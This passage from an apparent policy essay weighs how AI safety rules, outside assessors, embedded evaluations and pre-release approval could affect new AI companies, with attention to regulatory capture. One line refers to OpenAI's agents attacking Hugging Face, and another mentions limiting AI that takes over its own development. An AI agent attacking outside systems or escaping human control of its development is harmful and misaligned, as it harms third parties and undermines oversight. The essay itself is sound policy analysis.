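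The shortage of assessors could hurt entrants even if every template were neutral. Assessors with limited time will reasonably give priority to the most capable models, which mostly belong to incumbents. The EU Code partly addresses this by letting a developer proceed without an outside evaluator if it has looked for one and couldn't find one. That would spare an entrant the wait, but buyers would have less reason to trust its product.

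More assessors wouldn't be enough if developers controlled what they could see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce's staff can read safety case documents, selected internal tests and the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI doesn't pay for the work, but it approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. It can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

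In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed free to speak to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly retreating from a promise of employee-like access. Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its access supports his complaint. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

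Those standards are now forming around a few large companies. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. Assessors will gain most of their early experience with models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and may know less about testing systems that work differently.

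Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method that should suit unusual designs better. The assessor would try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims, so a company with a new kind of system could choose claims that fit it. The assessor would still need to understand that system.

Stricter qualifications for assessors would make their reports more trustworthy, but fewer assessors would be available at first. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole in the White House accord. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule that only accredited firms do this work. Her question is still fair, because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

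*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One of its writers works at Transluce, another has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. Expertise in this field is so scarce that companies, assessors and policy researchers draw on the same people. No one has yet published data on how long developers wait for an assessor, how much they pay, or whether assessors ask for more evidence about unfamiliar systems.

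### Who is asking for rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent recent proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants frontier companies first to admit embedded evaluators, then to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, he wants governments to seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five of them, including mandatory risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

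Anthropic would benefit commercially from some of this. It already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost Anthropic less than its rivals, the pattern Salop and Scheffman described. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere.

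But the rivals Amodei wants to bind are other frontier companies, which are mostly richer than any entrant. A speed limit on those companies alone would help smaller firms catch up, whereas a limit on everyone would keep a company that is a year behind a year behind. An entrant therefore has more reason to worry about how widely a limit applies than about who proposed it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. OpenAI had its own reasons to support the plan and to propose shared safety checks. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face had damaged its reputation, so it stood to gain from looking responsible. It would also benefit from a rule that made competitors take the precautions it was already adopting. These interests don't mean that the precautions are unnecessary.

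Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, calls the plan a cartel. Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries and competes with several companies that support the plan, so Gomez has a commercial reason to oppose standards those companies write. He accepts that AI needs safety rules but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them and relax competition law for themselves.

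His main historical example is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings counted under its capital rules. It didn't publish criteria for adding others, and 25 years later there were again only three. These firms later gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages, while the companies selling the securities paid their fees.

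Gomez's account is incomplete. The commission recognized four more agencies between 1982 and 1992, but mergers brought the number back to three. In 2006 Congress created a formal registration process by law, and several new agencies qualified, yet the original three still issue the great majority of ratings. Admitting more agencies therefore did little to reduce their dominance, which suggests that reputation and familiarity, as well as regulation, kept them ahead.

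The example also applies more to assessors than to AI developers, because the designation kept out other rating firms but did not stop new companies from issuing bonds. The AI equivalent would be a government that recognized only METR, Apollo and a few others. Publishing the criteria for assessors and paying them fees that don't depend on the result would reduce that danger. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one of the conflicts of interest that rating firms had, but it still depends on OpenAI for access.

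Gomez's other example is car manufacturers' 1985 exemption from European competition rules. The manufacturers had argued that they should control who sold and repaired cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. That control is more like a developer's power to choose its own assessors than a barrier against rival developers.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety rules are at serious risk of capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can also use their own evaluations and safety practices to steer governments towards voluntary standards and away from binding ones.

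The record so far fits Yew and Judge's concern better than the fear that incumbents will use the law to exclude entrants. California's legislators dropped audits and raised the revenue threshold, New York's cut the fines, and the White House settled for voluntary promises. If large companies had wanted rules that burdened small rivals, the thresholds should have fallen. But these changes don't show who lobbied for them, and everyone could later be expected to follow a voluntary standard.

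### Proposals for approval before release

A law that required approval before release would affect new companies much more. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours such a system. A developer would need a regulator's permission to begin large-scale training and again to release the model, and monitoring would continue after release. The proposal covers only the largest AI projects, so it would not affect most new companies either.

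Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that simply copying drug approval would work for frontier AI. Regulators would struggle to define the product, because developers keep changing their models and other companies build on them. Regulators also know much less about the possible harms of AI than about the side effects of drugs, and some of those harms could spread well beyond a model's users. Carpenter developed some of the approval models described earlier and sees benefits in approval in other fields, so the doubts don't come from a general dislike of regulation. The paper recommends learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

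The delay could matter more than the paperwork. If a model loses half its commercial value each year, a six-month review removes about 29% of that value. An incumbent could sell its other products in the meantime, as with the Max 7, while an entrant with only one product would have no income. Two approval gates would make the entrant wait twice, the first time before it had anything to show investors.

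Approval could still help an unknown company if buyers trusted the regulator, as Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff predicted for products in general. The benefit would depend on having enough qualified reviewers to keep the wait for approval short. A regulator that opened today would have to recruit them from the few organizations that the leading developers already use.
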